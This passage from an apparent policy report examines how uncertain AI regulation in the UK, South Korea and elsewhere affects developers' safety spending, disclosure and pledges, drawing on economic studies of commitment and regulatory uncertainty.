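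European firms must now judge whether the December 2027 date will hold. A firm that sees a 40% chance of a second postponement, and so a 60% chance of enforcement, would wait again, by the earlier arithmetic. Finished standards would change that estimate more than another statement from a spokesman, but 14 months before the new date only one standard was finished.

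## United Kingdom and South Korea: a promised bill and suspended fines

The European Union and Colorado passed their laws and then changed the dates when they would apply. In July 2024 the United Kingdom promised binding duties for developers of the most powerful AI models, but by December 2026 it had not introduced a bill. South Korea's AI law took effect on schedule in January 2026, but the government announced that it would not fine anyone for at least a year.

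### Britain's undated promise

In March 2023 Britain's Conservative government published a white paper, or policy proposal, called *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It left AI to existing regulators, such as those for medicines and finance, which would apply five broad principles, including safety and fairness, without new powers. In February 2024 the government said that the most capable general-purpose models would probably need binding rules eventually, but that it wanted to understand the risks better before legislating.

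The Labour Party's manifesto for the July 2024 election went further, promising binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful models and a ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes. After Labour won, the King's Speech, in which the monarch reads out the government's programme for Parliament, said the government "will seek to establish the appropriate legislation" (Deniston, Edwards and Bond, *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*). The programme contained 40 legislative initiatives but no AI bill, an omission that Pinsent Masons' *King's Speech* (2024) called unexpected.

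The government then postponed the bill several times. In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that a law would come within a year and make developers' voluntary testing agreements legally binding. In February 2025 The Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill to align with the new Trump administration. In June the newspaper reported that Kyle now wanted a broader bill, which would also cover copyright and would have to wait for the next King's Speech.

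That speech, on 13 May 2026, again left out a separate AI bill, according to Jones's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill* (2026). It did include a Regulating for Growth Bill, which would let businesses test new products, including AI, in real settings under controlled conditions, according to Lewis Silkin's *Kings speech 2026 commercial technology and regulatory developments* (2026). The bill would put no duties on the developers Labour had intended to regulate.

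Andy Burnham, also of Labour, replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister later in 2026 and gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat in the cabinet. Narayan said at the party conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports his argument that Britain had already in effect banned superintelligence, meaning AI that could escape human control. He said the country lacked the electricity and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there.

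John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, replied that Narayan was overstating the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a civil lawsuit from the owners, not a ban. Even if Narayan were right about the law, his argument would apply only to models built in Britain, and British people mostly use models built elsewhere.

On 12 October Narayan sounded more willing to legislate, saying in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, "We will legislate wherever necessary" (Narayan, 2026). Less than two months later, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law on frontier AI and said that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty. This nearly withdrew the 2024 promise, though he did not say so.

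Labour did keep the other half of its manifesto pledge, the ban on explicit deepfakes. This half was easier to keep because police can prosecute a person in Britain who makes such an image, and the ban gave leading developers little reason to withhold their models.

### The fear of losing access

Explaining his position on BBC television on 6 December, Reynolds warned that Britain could take a legal step and then find that it had "lost access to the frontier models" (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). He added that no single country could pass such a law, and that having rules with nobody to regulate was as bad as having all the developers and no rules. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes him as saying that it was "not as easy" as passing a law to remove the risks.

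This is the threat of departure described at the start of the report. Britain is more exposed to it than most large economies because it buys its most advanced AI from abroad and is a smaller market than the European Union. American developers also have their government's support, since the Trump administration has told its AI testing centre to oppose burdensome foreign rules.

The figures suggest that the fear is reasonable but somewhat exaggerated. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. Smith uses these numbers to argue that regulation already reduces Britain's access to models. But about nine in ten releases reached the EU without a delay, even though it has an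 AI law with heavy fines. Britain had no such law, and developers still delayed or withheld some releases there, so other causes must matter too. The figures also combine short delays with permanent absences, which are much worse for customers.

Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, answered that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Blaise Metreweli, the head of the intelligence service MI6, had just called for testing before release to become the norm. Her position is compatible with Reynolds's, because testing could become the norm without a law, but the government would then have nothing to enforce if a developer skipped it.

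Labour could have foreseen most of the difficulty in 2024. The leading developers were already foreign and could have withheld their products. Trump's return was uncertain in July 2024 but clearly possible. The biggest change was probably in the weight ministers gave to economic growth and good relations with Washington.

There is also little evidence that the government wanted to bind itself. It published no draft, and "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" commits ministers to very little. Kyle said in November 2024 that a law would come within a year, but this was only a minister's statement, and the year passed without a law. The British case therefore shows time inconsistency only in part. Ministers found the policy less attractive as the time to carry it out approached, but they had never made a promise that would have been hard to break.

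Ministers' reasons for waiting have also changed. In 2024 their predecessors wanted to understand the risks first. In 2025 the reported reasons were American policy and a wish for a broader bill. At the 2026 party conference Narayan considered a law unnecessary, and in December Reynolds considered it counterproductive. To predict when Britain will legislate, a developer would need to know which of these obstacles has to be removed.

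### The Security Institute without a statute

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, employs more than 100 technical specialists. The Conservative government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and Labour renamed it in February 2025. It tests models for dangerous abilities, tries to defeat their safeguards, does research and advises ministers. It needs no special law to do this, as long as a developer provides the model or sells access to it.

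A developer can legally refuse to cooperate with AISI. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, states that AISI is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see new models before release or hear about incidents, or that anyone will act if it considers a model dangerous and the developer disagrees. AISI can warn ministers, but they also have no power designed to stop a frontier model.

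The institute has kept its access to models so far, though unevenly. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed to government testing, but Politico reported the following April that most had not yet let the institute test models before release. Later in 2024, the institute and its American counterpart jointly examined new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Google told Time magazine in August 2025 that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after releasing it.

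In an October 2026 statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan said that the government had spent several weeks working with developers and the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release (Narayan, 2026). The word "retain" implies that ministers had seen some risk of losing that access. AISI was by then testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, among other models, according to the same statement. Nobody publishes a list of the models the institute requested but did not receive, so outsiders cannot work out how often developers cooperate.

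Since Trump's June order, US officials have had a say in which "trusted partners" see a model early, so they may influence whether the institute is one of them. The export controls on Anthropic's models went further, since their licence requirement for foreigners would have covered British testers. Under such controls, a company ordered by a British statute to hand over a model would still need an American export licence.

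The institute has also made it harder for the government to legislate. Constantin, citing The Guardian, reports that officials fear a new regulator could lead AISI to lose its early access to American tools. This resembles the data centre example with the roles reversed. The government spent years building a team whose most valuable work depends on early access, and the companies can now threaten to withdraw that access if the terms get worse for them. The threat has limits, because developers gain from free expert testing and would look bad if they ended it. But ministers' fear of asking for a legal right of access suggests they are not very sure that voluntary access will last.

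Byrne's committee wants Parliament to supply the missing powers. It listed ten gaps, including the lack of compulsory access to models, mandatory incident reporting, a power to stop deployment and whistleblower protection. It also proposed a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. The committee accepted that most of the advanced models come from American and Chinese firms beyond Britain's reach, and began collecting evidence on a global convention for 2027, when the UK will chair the G20 group of large economies.

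### A smaller law by another route

The government has been adding some AI powers to a different bill, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which extends duties to protect essential services such as energy, health and drinking water. Companies it covers would have to report a serious incident within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 72, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

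The government tabled an AI amendment on 19 October, a week after Narayan said it was considering how to strengthen the bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment's purpose as understanding how AI security incidents happen and preventing repeats. More detailed rules would follow a consultation with industry.

Smith offers a more alarming reading, in which a developer could count as a critical supplier, wherever it was based, if an energy company relied on its model. The government could then inspect the developer, require tests and impose sanctions for refusal. Smith objects that ministers introduced the power at the last main stage for amendments, when Parliament had perhaps one day to examine it. This procedural objection is strong, because a company deciding whether to supply British hospitals would want to know how far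 the power reaches before Parliament approves it. The promised consultation would help only with the details.

If the clause becomes law in that form, Britain will have some of the powers that Labour promised in 2024, but only over AI that matters to essential services. A month after the government tabled it, Byrne's committee still listed the lack of statutory access to models as a gap. Reynolds argued against compulsory testing on 6 December, and the bill was due back in the House of Lords the next day. Developers could therefore hear one minister reject a testing duty while another sought a power that might let officials impose something similar.

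### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Much of the Act supports the industry, in areas such as data centres and training, and the rest imposes the duties below.

| Duty | Who has to comply | When a fine is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Tell users in advance that a product uses AI | Businesses offering generative or "high-impact" AI | For the breach itself |
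| Label generated content, and make deepfakes clearly recognisable | Businesses offering generative AI | After ignoring an official order |
| Manage risks, explain results, provide human oversight and keep records | Businesses offering high-impact AI, in fields such as health, hiring and lending | After ignoring an official order |
| Assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor incidents and report to the government | Developers of systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations | After ignoring an official order |
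| Appoint a representative in South Korea | Foreign companies with no office there and large sales or many users | For the breach itself |

The computing threshold for the safety duties is the same as in Biden's 2023 order and ten times the EU's figure. A system must also use the most advanced technology and pose serious risks to people's lives or rights. When the Act took effect, officials said no existing model met all of these conditions. The strongest models of late 2026 may well meet them, but developers seldom publish how much computing they used, and the Korean government would need their cooperation to find out.

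South Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), while the EU's maximum for developers of general-purpose models is at least €15 million. A large developer would hardly notice the Korean fine. The developer would care more about an official order to correct a breach or suspend a service, or about a public dispute with a government whose citizens use AI heavily.

### A year or more without fines

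Before the Act took effect, the science ministry, which administers it, announced a period of at least one year without fines. It said it would investigate companies during that time only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious violations of rights. The ministry explained that companies needed time to adapt to the new law. The government also wants South Korea to become one of the world's three leading AI powers, and did not want early penalties to hold back local firms.

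Under the terms announced then, the earliest possible date for a fine is 22 January 2027. The suspension is ministry policy, not part of the Act, so the ministry can lengthen it with another announcement. Companies therefore need to check the latest notice as well as the statute.

Start-ups complained about the law even with fines suspended. Startup Alliance, an industry group, surveyed 101 AI start-ups in December 2025 and found that only about 2% had a plan for complying. Many did not know the law well, and others had trouble telling whether their products counted as high-impact. The group's co-head, Lim Jung-wook, asked why Korean companies had to be the first in the world to do this. The EU had passed its AI Act earlier but staggered the start dates, so Korean firms faced a fuller set of duties sooner.

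Human rights groups had the opposite complaint. Minbyun, an association of lawyers, argued that the Act did very little to protect citizens. Its provisions mainly protect "users", often the hospitals, banks and public bodies that buy AI, and do much less for the patients and borrowers assessed with it. Suspending fines makes this weakness worse, because someone harmed by an unlabelled deepfake in 2026 cannot expect the ministry to punish the company that failed to label it.

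Both complaints have merit, but the suspension addresses only the one from start-ups. It gives them time, but the ministry's guidance and help desk will matter more in helping them work out whether a product is high-impact.

Announcing that a law will go unenforced for a time has some advantages over postponing it. The duties still take effect, so companies can learn how to meet them and the ministry can find out which ones are unclear. The government also doesn't have to reopen the statute. When Europe reopened its law, opponents got a chance to weaken its content as well as delay it. But non-enforcement favours companies that ignore the law over competitors that obey it. To outsiders, it also looks like the US decision in May 2025 not to enforce its rule on chip exports, which turned out to be a step towards repeal.

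### What the two signals tell a firm

Developers can already read their duties under South Korean law, but they do not know what a British frontier AI law would require. They can prepare for a British law only through general safety spending, such as better testing and security.

It also has to guess the date. In the earlier waiting example, a firm could prepare for 10 at its leisure or for 16 in a rush. Suppose it is sure that a law will come one day, puts the chance of its arrival in any one year at h, and can earn 10% a year on its money. If it waits until the law arrives, its expected cost in today's money, V, satisfies

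V = 16h + (1 − h)V/1.1, so V = 17.6h/(0.1 + h).

Waiting costs more than 10 if h is above about 13%. A firm that puts the yearly chance at 20% therefore prepares now, because it expects waiting to cost 11.7, while one that puts it at 10% expects a cost of 8.8 and waits. Neither firm is being unreasonable, even though both have heard the same ministers.

In practice, nearly every firm would probably wait. A British bill takes months to pass and often gives companies more time before it takes effect. If a firm can prepare in that time at the ordinary price of 10, waiting is always cheaper, because the firm keeps its money for longer and may never have to spend it. Merely promising a bill therefore gives firms almost no reason to prepare early for its particular duties.

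The South Korean suspension gives firms a better reason to prepare, if they believe it will end. By the earlier arithmetic, a firm would prepare in 2026 if it thought the chance of fines beginning in January 2027 was above 62.5%. However, the suspension lasts "at least a year", so January 2027 is only the earliest date that fines could begin. This assures firms of leniency until then much more strongly than it assures them of enforcement afterwards.

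The ministry will also be tempted, as Europe was, to extend the period if most start-ups are still unready in January. But enforcement would be much less disruptive than in Europe because the fines are so small, and the ministry could start with a few large companies that have had plenty of time to prepare.

The same small fines weaken the incentive to comply. If compliance costs a start-up 50 million won, paying a single fine of 30 million is cheaper, even if the fine is certain. In the earlier example, a firm had to meet the rule once enforcement began, but some Korean firms may choose to pay the fine instead. For those firms, the end of the suspension matters only if the ministry also orders them to correct breaches, which it can do repeatedly until they comply.

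## How developers' safety work and disclosure responded

The earlier examples suggest that firms will put off preparing for rules they doubt, continue the safety work that benefits them anyway, and keep quiet about serious flaws. The best test would compare what developers spent on safety before and after a government changed course, but developers almost never publish these figures. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked companies how many technical staff worked mainly on safety research. Five companies answered the survey, but only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number, "10+". OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their teams but did not give their sizes.

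OpenAI said its non-profit foundation plans to invest at least $1 billion in the year from March 2026, with "AI resilience" as a core area. That money also covers health, and the figure does not show how much OpenAI spends on testing its own models.

In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found that only IBM and Writer, of the 13 developers they examined, had published what their main model cost. IBM broke down its $10 million cost into data, experiments and training, but did not list safety separately.

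Most of the evidence therefore comes from safety policies, model reports and independent ratings. These sources are a better record of what companies announce than of what they do, and the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are truthful.

### Transparency scores

Wan and colleagues scored each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether it publishes the results of its risk tests. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 89% of them. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025, close to the first edition's 37 in 2023.

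Much of this fall comes from changes in the index. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and several of the rest became stricter. The 2025 edition also added companies, such as xAI, which scored 14. Only seven companies submitted their own reports, down from 14 the year before. For the other six, the researchers had to rely on public documents, so they could have missed information that a company would have revealed on request.

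Some companies became more secretive. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published its training computation, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, even though its overall score was among the highest.

The revocation of Biden's order in January 2025, between the two editions, does not explain the decline well. Companies had sent their reports under that order to the Commerce Department, not to the public, so ending the duty would not directly have lowered a public score. Wan and colleagues suggest instead that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, that companies may regard details of their computing as a competitive secret, and that publishing risks can expose a company to lawsuits from people those risks have harmed. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, which helps sales, but only four tested for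 risks before release and published the results at launch.

Scores also varied too much for uncertain rules to be the main influence. American companies faced the same federal policy, yet they scored between 14 and 95. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses averaged more than twice the score of those that serve both businesses and consumers, probably because a business that builds on a model takes on some of its risks and asks for assurances. Uncertainty could still have lowered every score somewhat, but the index has no comparison group of similar companies with stable rules to test this.

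A little evidence suggests that a definite rule affects what companies disclose. Google added harmful manipulation to the risks in its safety framework, which the EU's Code of Practice also names as a risk. The code's signatories scored 11 points higher than other companies, but Wan and colleagues do not attribute the difference to the code, which appeared midway through their work. The signatories were probably more open to begin with.

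### Ratings of safety practices

The Future of Life Institute rates a wider range of practices, including testing, safety policies and whistleblower protections. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 to 4.3. The table shows its ratings beside the changes in transparency scores.

| Company | Change in transparency score, 2024 to 2025 | Safety rating, July 2026 | Safety grade compared with December 2025 |
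|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | −5 | 2.66 | Unchanged |
| OpenAI | −14 | 2.28 | Lower |
| Google | −6 | 2.01 | Unchanged |
| Meta | −29 | 1.32 | Higher |
| xAI | Not scored in 2024 | 0.65 | Lower |
| Mistral | −37 | 0.33 | Not rated in 2025 |

Of the eight companies that the institute had rated before, four received lower grades, three kept the same grade and one received a higher grade. These changes should also be read with caution, because the institute added a reviewer and two indicators, on serious incidents and military use, which may have pulled some grades down. The experts also chose their own weights. Two of the 37 indicators reward companies for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, so a company could lose marks on both even if it ran careful tests.

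Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. During the same period, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped earlier voluntary pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous.

This contrast fits the earlier distinction between two kinds of safety spending. Companies wrote documents that particular laws were about to require, and the EU had not postponed the European duties involved. Anthropic keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal obligations, alongside its voluntary policy. But a framework costs much less than a pause, so cost may explain the difference just as well as the credibility of the deadlines does. The institute also found that the frameworks often lacked measurable thresholds and independent audits.

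The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, nine days before the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models. Its ratings therefore cannot show how developers reacted to those restrictions, the sharpest reversal in American policy.

### Anthropic gives up its pledge to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards required at each. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

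On 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed this commitment. Version 3.0 of the policy lists the safeguards that the company plans to adopt whatever its rivals do, and separately recommends stronger ones for the whole industry. Anthropic also promised a public roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Outside experts will review these reports in certain circumstances.

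Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement. The first was that its tests had not produced clear answers. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. The company had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous. By the time such a study ends, more powerful models are available.

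Anthropic also blamed an "anti-regulatory political climate". It had hoped to be able to coordinate with governments by the time its models reached the higher levels, but governments had acted slowly and turned their attention to competitiveness and growth. Its last reason was that one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. It cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which judged that protecting a model's weights from the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

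In the same week, Anthropic wrote that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company told Business Insider the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

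No other developer appears to have publicly linked a change in its safety policy to the state of regulation in this way. However, Anthropic complained that rules were missing, not that they were unpredictable. When Anthropic changed its policy, federal policy had been consistently light for a year, and the reversal of June 2026 had not yet happened. The announcement is better evidence of a different problem with unreliable governments. Anthropic had made a demanding promise partly because it expected governments to act later, and it withdrew the promise when they did not.

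Even that link is hard to isolate, since competition would have put a developer that paused at a disadvantage under almost any rules that did not bind every leading developer. New capabilities also mattered. In 2023 Anthropic's models were far from the higher levels and the pledge required little of the company, but by 2026 it expected to reach those levels and wanted to change the policy first. Liability for broken promises may have played a part, but Anthropic did not mention it.

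The episode looks like time inconsistency inside a company. Anthropic had wanted to be bound, since it describes the original policy as a "forcing function" that would make safeguards a condition of launching models. A board member defended the new version as an alternative to "tying [ourselves] to the mast", a reference to Odysseus that economists often use for commitment devices. But the original commitment was not very firm, because Anthropic wrote the policy and could rewrite it. Anthropic had revised it four more times by 8 July, according to the version list in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

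Anthropic can reply that an open revision is better than a promise it expects to break. It also kept the safeguards against chemical and biological weapons it had introduced in May 2025, and said it had been able to adopt them at reasonable cost. But one of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers judged that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The reviewers feared a race to the bottom in which each company would excuse itself by pointing to the others.

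The model by Han and colleagues showed that a pledge that depends on rivals can still have value, but others must be able to detect and punish cheating. Nobody has built a system to do that for a pause. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that the world should have the option to slow down frontier development, but the company would not pause alone. OpenAI took a similar position. The Future of Life Institute notes that such proposals don't specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

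### Evidence from power plants and other industries

Regulatory uncertainty is easier to study in industries where firms install equipment that researchers can count and where the rules are less certain for some firms than for others. Dorsey (2017), in *Waiting on the Courts*, found such a case among American coal-fired power plants. The federal Clean Air Interstate Rule was going to limit their pollution, but a legal challenge made it uncertain whether some of them would have to comply.

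In *Waiting for the Courts* (2019), Dorsey compared the change in pollution at plants in the more uncertain states with the change at plants elsewhere. This method, known as difference-in-differences, removes the influence of anything that affected both groups equally, such as a national change in fuel prices. Plants that were less likely to face the rule bought fewer expensive pollution controls and reduced their pollution by less. After the court decided to enforce the rule, many of them switched to the expensive equipment. An early draft, which used the same comparison between states, estimated that the uncertainty raised compliance costs by $386 million.

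This closely resembles the earlier example of a firm deciding whether to prepare early, but the study measures the effect of a low chance of regulation, which is not quite the same as uncertainty. If the government had said firmly that these plants would never have to comply, their owners would presumably have bought even less equipment. The extra cost arose because the rule applied in the end.

Fabrizio (2013), in *The Effect of Regulatory Uncertainty on Investment*, asked whether a government's past reversals make firms doubt its new policies. Many US states have adopted standards that require electricity suppliers to get part of their power from renewable sources. Some of these states had earlier passed and then repealed a major reform of their electricity markets. If investors remembered the repeal, they would expect the new standard to be less durable and would invest less.

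The raw averages fit this prediction. In states that did not repeal reforms, annual investment in new renewable capacity rose from 28 megawatts before the standard to 204 after it. In states that did, it rose from 45 to 108, a 64% smaller increase. But the second group has only 26 yearly observations after the standard, and its states may also have had weaker utilities or less wind, so the averages don't show how much of the difference came from a loss of trust.

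Fabrizio's question matters for AI because companies may judge a new government promise by how the government treated an unrelated one. A developer that watched the Commerce Department abandon its chip export rule might put less trust in the department's later promises about model testing. The comparison is imperfect because a safety team, unlike a wind farm, usually doesn't get part of its income from the policy.

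Gulen and Ion (2016), in *Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment*, covered a much wider range of companies. They compared companies' capital investment with a news-based index of policy uncertainty. Investment was considerably lower when uncertainty was high, especially at companies whose investments were hard to reverse and those that depended on government spending. Purdue University's *Research examines negative impact of economic policy uncertainty* (2017) adds that the effect was negative in both the short and long term.

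The effect is greater on irreversible investment, as the option value of waiting predicts, which makes the finding more than a simple correlation. Still, newspapers write more about uncertain policy during crises, when companies cut investment for other reasons. The index also mixes taxes, spending and regulation, and capital investment includes factories and offices as well as anything that makes products safer.

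Two later studies look at research, which is closer to AI safety work than a factory is. Wang, Wurgler and Zhang (2023), in *Policy Uncertainty Reduces Green Investment*, studied subsidy uncertainty caused by the weather in Chinese cities. Weather affects air pollution, which affects how the government allocates environmental subsidies, so unusual weather makes subsidies less predictable for reasons outside firms' control. Firms in cities with more of this uncertainty spent less on green research, applied for fewer patents and employed fewer research staff. Gavriilidis, Känzig and colleagues (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Effects of Climate Policy Uncertainty*, found that uncertainty reduced research and investment most at firms with high exposure to climate change. Emissions fell along with output, so uncertainty can reduce a harm by making an industry produce less.

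However, Brooke Wang found that American firms facing uncertain climate policy adopted more technology to reduce their pollution, and that their emissions fell without a drop in production. In those periods, polluting firms also faced more penalties from the Environmental Protection Agency, and large investors sold more of their shares. The response probably depends on whether firms expect rules to become weaker or stricter. A polluter that fears a stricter rule and is already paying fines has reason to act, while a plant may wait if it hopes a court will strike down a rule.

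### How far these findings apply to AI

The closest AI counterpart to an expensive pollution control is a data centre secure enough to stop a foreign government from stealing a model. It costs a great deal and has few other uses, so the studies suggest that doubts about the rules would delay it more than they would delay ordinary testing. The delay should still be shorter than it was at the power plants, because a developer has reason to protect its trade secrets even without a rule, while a power company gains little from cleaner smoke unless a rule requires it.

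Competition may weaken the effect further. Bonaime, Gulen and Ion (2017), in *Does Policy Uncertainty Affect Mergers and Acquisitions?*, found that uncertainty discouraged mergers less when competition kept companies from delaying the deal. Frontier developers are under similar pressure to release models, so they are unlikely to stop building because the rules are unclear. The World Bank's figures on AI investment show no sign that they have. But pressure to launch on time does not make a company prepare for a doubtful safety rule, and may even encourage it to move staff from compliance to the launch.

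None of these studies gives an estimate that can be applied to AI. They make it plausible that uncertain rules delay costly and irreversible safety work, but they give much less reason to expect developers to do less of the testing they need for their own purposes.

### Reporting flaws

LawAI, a legal research institute, accepts that companies might be reluctant to disclose serious incidents, and considers this a reason to make reporting mandatory. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers to report "critical safety incidents". LawAI finds it unclear whether these laws covered the hack of Hugging Face, and a company that wanted to stay silent could probably get legal advice that it was allowed to.

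The shutdown of Anthropic's models in June 2026 gave companies a concrete reason to stay silent, although the report to officials did not come from Anthropic. Amazon had discussed its security concerns with officials, according to a Reuters account in *Anthropic Fable 5 Shutdown Raises Questions About U.S. AI Oversight*. Published reporting did not establish who began that discussion or how much it affected the decision. A contributor to the forum discussion *The Once and Future Fable* predicted that laboratories would now develop capabilities silently and wait for a new administration. This is a guess about incentives, and it would be difficult to check because outsiders would not see capabilities that were successfully concealed.

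Amazon's involvement could also encourage disclosure, because a developer has less to gain from staying silent about flaws when its customers and investors test its models. In the earlier disclosure example, a 20% chance that an outsider would find the serious flaw and cause a shutdown anyway would raise the developer's threshold from 12.5% to 32.5%, just enough for it to report the flaw.

Anthropic continued to disclose problems after June, such as its model's mistaken visa applications in October. But by then the government was watching Anthropic more closely than any other developer, and the company was about to sell shares to the public. Its behaviour may therefore be weak evidence of how a developer would act if nobody were watching it.

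There is better evidence that public scrutiny makes companies share more. For the 2024 transparency index, developers published new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. In 2025, after Wan and colleagues sent each company its provisional score, companies clarified or updated an average of 18.9 items, and the average score rose by almost 10 points. For example, 16 companies had made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration that included securing model weights, but 11 of them had published nothing about this by the end of 2024. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies described their security measures, some for the first time.

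Some answers to the Future of Life Institute's survey were also unflattering. OpenAI replied that outside testers had finished their safety tests only after many of its own teams were already using the model, and that it had no written policy requiring it to tell any outside body if a model exceeded the company's limit for unacceptable risk. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, had welcomed five companies' answers to the previous survey as a win for transparency. Five companies also answered in 2026, but xAI, which had taken part before, did not.

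This kind of scrutiny depends on whether companies are willing to take part, and the number that prepared their own reports for the transparency index halved in a year. One company that declined said it did not consider itself an AI developer, and another said it was too busy.

The two bodies of evidence conflict less than they seem to, because the ratchet effect concerns serious flaws and officials who can act on them. The new information in the 2024 index mostly concerned data workers, computing and the terms of use. Such facts may embarrass a company but seldom justify shutting down a model, and the researchers had no power to do so.

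A government could therefore get many more reports and still not learn about the dangers that concern it most. Who receives the reports may matter as much as whether the law requires them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine reporting systems from safety-critical industries and considers, among other differences, whether the agency that receives the reports is also a regulator.

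## Ways for a government to bind itself

A government that wants developers to prepare early and report serious flaws has to arrange to be penalized if it breaks its own promises. Barthélemy and Mengus (2024), in *Time-consistent implementation in macroeconomic games*, represent the size of that penalty by a single number, κ. The government has full discretion when κ is zero, so its announcements mean nothing, and it always does what it announced when κ is infinite. Real governments are somewhere in between. A minister who goes back on a speech may suffer only embarrassment, while breaking a law or a treaty usually brings a larger penalty.

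In the data centre example, a government that imposes strict rules after the firm has built gains 7 if it had promised moderate rules and 25 if it had promised light ones. If breaking a promise carries a penalty of 10, the moderate promise is credible even if the government never deals with another investor, but the light promise is not.

Barthélemy and Mengus also ask how large κ must be to rule out self-fulfilling outcomes, such as an industry that does not prepare because it expects a postponement. They find that a threat need only be strong enough to change behaviour. For example, a central bank that wants to stop banks from counting on a rescue can promise one slightly smaller than it will want to provide when the time comes, rather than promise never to rescue them. Almost any κ above zero is enough if choices vary smoothly, but κ generally has to be larger if they are all-or-nothing.

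Preparing for an AI rule is closer to all-or-nothing. Suppose the government loses 8 by enforcing the whole rule against an unready industry, and proportionally less by enforcing part of it. If a firm's cost of rushing shrinks in the same proportion, the earlier threshold applies to the share of duties enforced, so firms prepare if they expect the government to enforce more than 62.5% of them. A promise to enforce 65% even if firms are unready is credible if κ is above 5.2, but a promise to enforce everything requires a κ above 8. A government whose κ is 6 would therefore get a better-prepared industry by promising to enforce 65% of the duties than by promising to enforce all of them.

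### Statutes that restrain officials

The European and Colorado cases showed that a legislature can rewrite its own statute. A statute can still restrain officials between votes, and evidence from telecommunications suggests that this restraint matters a great deal. A telephone network, like a data centre, is hard to move once built. *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment* (Levy and Spiller, 1994) compared telecommunications regulation in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom. It found that many different procedures could work, as long as something kept officials from acting arbitrarily.

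*Regulation, Institutions, and Commitment in the British Telecommunications Sector* (Spiller and Vogelsang, 1994) reports that investment jumped in Britain even though the country had little experience of regulating utilities and no constitutional protection against official discretion. British Telecom's licence supplied some of that protection, because the regulator could change it only with the company's agreement or after referring the matter to a separate competition commission.

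An AI statute could work similarly by listing the grounds on which officials may restrict a model, requiring written reasons and letting the developer sue. But officials may then lack the power to deal with a danger that does not fit the list. Governments are aware of such drawbacks. *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule* (Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan, 1992) argues that policymakers hold back from strong commitments largely because breaking them is so damaging.

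### Independent agencies and escape clauses

A government can also hand a decision to people who do not share its temptations. Europe had few independent regulators in the early 1980s but many by the end of the century. *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Capitalism* (Gilardi 2005) finds that governments created them partly to reassure investors in privatised utilities and partly to protect their policies from their successors.

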